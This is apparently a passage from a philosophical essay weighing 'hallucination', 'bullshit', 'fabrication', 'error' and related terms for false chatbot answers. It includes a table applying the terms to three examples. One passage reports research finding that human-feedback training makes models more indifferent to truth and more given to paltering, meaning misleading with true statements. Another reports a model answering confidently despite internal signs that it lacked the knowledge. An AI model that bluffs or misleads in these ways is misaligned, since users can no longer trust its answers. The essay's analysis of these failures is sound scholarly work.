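This version has the advantage that researchers can check it against training methods. It fits some of them well, such as human ratings that favour confident answers over hedged ones. But ordinary right-or-wrong scoring rewards truth, and is indifferent only in giving a wrong answer the same score as no answer. A penalty for errors removes that indifference too. By the standard of *The Polite Liar*, then, whether a model bullshits depends on how its developer trained it.

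#### Motives, compasses and useful answers

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025), a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, argues that bullshit requires a motive. Actors rehearsing a play and people singing along to a song are indifferent to the truth of the words, but nobody accuses them of bullshitting. Frankfurt's bullshitters do harm because they pursue some other aim at the expense of truth, and Routledge finds no such aim in a chatbot.

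He also denies that predicting words is unrelated to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. But just as a compass is unreliable near the magnetic pole, likely words are a poor guide to facts that the training text seldom or never mentions, such as most people's birthdays.

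Gunkel and Coghlan, in a 2025 reply that Wyatt summarises, keep the word "bullshit" but apply it to a model's answers instead of the process that produces them. They give three reasons. Developers tune many models for correctness, so calling those models wholly indifferent to truth is misleading, although some of their answers are still bullshit. Judging the output doesn't require comparing a program with a person who could care about the truth but doesn't. It also allows some answers to be bullshit and others not.

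Wyatt illustrates the third reason with two examples. When asked for five recent articles on a theory of truth, ChatGPT lists five that don't exist. When asked to review a draft paper, Claude finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call only the first answer bullshit, but both count as bullshit on the Glasgow philosophers' account.

Wyatt then defines bullshit as an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry but that doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The invented articles fit this definition, and so does a menu that describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas". But the definition seems to cover too much. If a clerk at the ferry office misreads the timetable and tells a passenger 18:20, the answer counts as bullshit because it doesn't help the passenger, even though the clerk made an honest mistake. The main reason for using Frankfurt's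 concept was that it separated bullshit from honest mistakes.

Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit" also leaves out some of what chatbots write. Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a false answer. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion does, so an apology isn't bullshit in Frankfurt's exact sense. An empty apology may still be objectionable, but calling it bullshit would require a broader definition.

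#### What the word does in practice

The Glasgow philosophers recommend "bullshit" partly because they expect it to discourage people from treating chatbots as human. Routledge thinks the word does harm in universities by encouraging bans that don't work and cutting off discussion of how students could use the tools well. In the journal version of his reply, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he calls for terms that criticise particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for explanations that sound confident but have no basis. In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025), Tigard likewise asks when calling bullshit on a chatbot is a good idea.

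These claims are about how people react to a word, so they need the same kind of experiment as the claims about "hallucination". "Bullshit" would be awkward to test because most people know it as an insult. Many would take it to mean that the answer was worthless, which is closer to Wyatt's meaning than to Frankfurt's.

### What internal signals do to the charge of indifference

The studies of networks' internals count against the claim that models are always indifferent to truth. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has an internal signal of familiarity that affects whether it answers. Familiarity is a rough guide to whether an answer is likely to be right, so a model that answers less often when the signal is weak is responding to something relevant to truth.

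Other findings support the charge of bullshit. The Polish Bielik models clearly separated famous athletes from invented ones internally, but answered almost every question about both. This looks more like Frankfurt's bullshitter than a system that couldn't tell the two groups apart would, because the model has some relevant information that makes no difference to its answer. It also weakens KMWorld's argument that a model has nothing to disregard. Still, a signal that a researcher can read with a probe isn't a belief, and the model may be unable to use it.

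A third group of errors, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, fits neither description. Inside the network, these errors look much like correct answers, so the closest human comparison is an honest mistake.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) attempts to measure indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index". Any such measure has to compare what a model asserts with some estimate of what it treats as true, so it assumes that models have something like beliefs, and the paper does treat them as agents. It finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback goes along with greater indifference and more paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. This agrees with OpenAI's observation that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after that kind of training. If indifference can rise and fall with training, it isn't a fixed property of predicting the next word, contrary to what the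 Glasgow philosophers' argument implies.

When a model with web search writes "17:40" because the timetable contains it, the model is responding to evidence, as people expect of someone who cares about accuracy. But in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, models usually followed a lone false sentence too, so a model can follow a document closely without checking whether it is true.

### Fabrication and error

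Many researchers in the survey mentioned earlier chose "fabrication", which avoids the language of illness and suits invented references and quotations. But the word suggests intent. People fabricate alibis on purpose, and in science, fabricating results is a form of misconduct. Readers told that "the lawyer's brief contained fabricated cases" could think the lawyer invented them. The word is also too narrow, because a model that misreads a timetable or repeats an old blog post hasn't made anything up.

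"Error" implies that the answer failed to meet a standard and leaves open whether anyone intended the failure. It covers misreading, copying and invention. Pantsar and Fabry hesitate over the word because in software an error usually means a flaw in how developers built a program, and a model that works as its developers planned can still give a false answer. So at one point they suggest "issue". But "issue" hardly conveys that the answer was wrong, and most readers will take "error" in its ordinary sense anyway.

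A more serious complaint about "error" is that it doesn't convey that the answer was fluent and confident, or whether the model invented it. A few extra words can add these details, as in "the chatbot invented a check-in rule" or "the chatbot copied an old timetable".

### Doing without mental metaphors

Pantsar and Fabry want to drop the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps people understand one subject, the target, through a more familiar one, the source. Calling the mind a machine, for example, helps people use what they know about machines to think about minds. Pantsar and Fabry identify three ways a metaphor can fail: the two subjects may be too different, there may be no workable way to match their parts, or the source may itself be unclear.

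They argue that "hallucination" has all three faults, the third because specialists describe hallucinations in many different ways. Their objections to "confabulation" and "bullshit" concern the first and third faults. They then ask what metaphors offer that plain words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong" don't.

The weakest argument against "hallucination" is that the term is unclear. The two working definitions that Pantsar and Fabry quote say nearly the same thing, and Smith and colleagues, one of whom works in a psychiatry department, call hallucinations "relatively well-defined". The demand for similarity may also be too strict. One of the successful metaphors in the paper is "I'm a little rusty today". Minds don't literally rust, but the phrase works because listeners carry over only the idea of getting worse through lack of use. "Hallucination" could work in the same way if readers carried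 over only the idea of something that isn't there. Philosophical analysis alone can't settle whether readers also carry over the ideas of perception and consciousness.

It is harder to say what the metaphor adds. In a sentence such as "the chatbot hallucinated a court case", "hallucinated" means little more than "invented", except that it also suggests something about the machine's inner state. "Hallucination" is more useful as the name of a research field, where its vagueness lets people discuss related problems together.

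#### Errors and irregularities

Ariso and Bannister make a different distinction, between errors and what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called irregularities. An error, such as giving the wrong time for a ferry, is a mistake that other people can understand and correct. An irregularity breaks one of the basic certainties that people rely on to understand each other at all, so they can't see what it would mean to be wrong in that way. According to Ariso and Bannister, such output is "entirely incomprehensible to users". They want any replacement for "hallucination" to cover both errors and irregularities.

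The claim that Mars has 2.5 billion inhabitants might qualify as an irregularity, as might Copilot's answer that named Francis as the current pope and mentioned that he was dead. In both cases the reader wonders what the answer could mean, as well as what the right answer is. Distinguishing irregularities from ordinary errors helps describe how strange some output seems, but it sorts answers by their effect on readers, not by their cause. Copilot, for example, may have combined an old page with a new one. Irregularities may also be less dangerous than ordinary errors, since readers are more likely to notice them.

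### The terms applied to three cases

Three examples from earlier sections show how the terms differ. In the first, ChatGPT expanded PGGB as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". In the second, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but wrongly described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". In the third, Gemini accurately repeated what the hoax papers claimed about the made-up eye disease bixonimania.

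| Term | Invented acronym | Misdescribed article | Fake disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucination, meaning unfaithful to a source | No source to compare | Yes | No |
| Confabulation, meaning filling a gap | Yes | Probably | No |
| Confabulation, meaning wrong and arbitrary | If repeated answers vary | If repeated answers vary | No |
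| Soft bullshit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bullshit in Wyatt's sense | Yes | Yes | Depends on the question |
| Fabrication | Yes | Only the description | By the researchers |
| Error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irregularity | No | No | No |

Of the examples, the acronym fits the proposed replacements best. The model lacked a fact and supplied something with the right form, which is what people mean by both "confabulation" and "fabrication". It would take repeated trials to establish whether the answer was also arbitrary, because the definition concerns variation within one model. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different meaning, but that only shows variation between models. "Bullshit" fits the bluff, although a single answer can't show whether the model had an internal signal that it didn't know.

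In the second case, the article exists and only the description is wrong. "Fabricated citation" would lead a reader to needlessly check whether the article is real. "Confabulation" is a reasonable guess about the cause if the model had only the title, since it may have filled a gap, but the word is wrong if the model had the text and misread it. "Content-grounding failure" and the plainer "misrepresented the article" both describe the problem exactly without implying a cause.

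The fake disease is the hardest case for the metaphors. If the model was reading the hoax papers, it perceived only what was there, in whatever sense a model perceives, and it had no gap to fill. Only the researchers intended to make something up. A person who read the same papers and repeated their claims would be misinformed, or careless for missing the jokes about the Starship Enterprise. "Error" applies, but "repeated a false source" is more informative because it places the problem in how the system chooses and checks what it reads.

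Which terms apply in this case also depends on the wording of the question and the answer. A description of bixonimania doesn't help someone who asks what is wrong with their eyelids, so it is bullshit in Wyatt's sense, but it is useful to someone who asks what the two preprints claim. If Gemini had written that two preprints attribute a condition called bixonimania to blue light, the sentence would have been true. "Soft bullshit" is the only term in the table that would clearly still apply to it, because the Glasgow philosophers also use that term for true answers.
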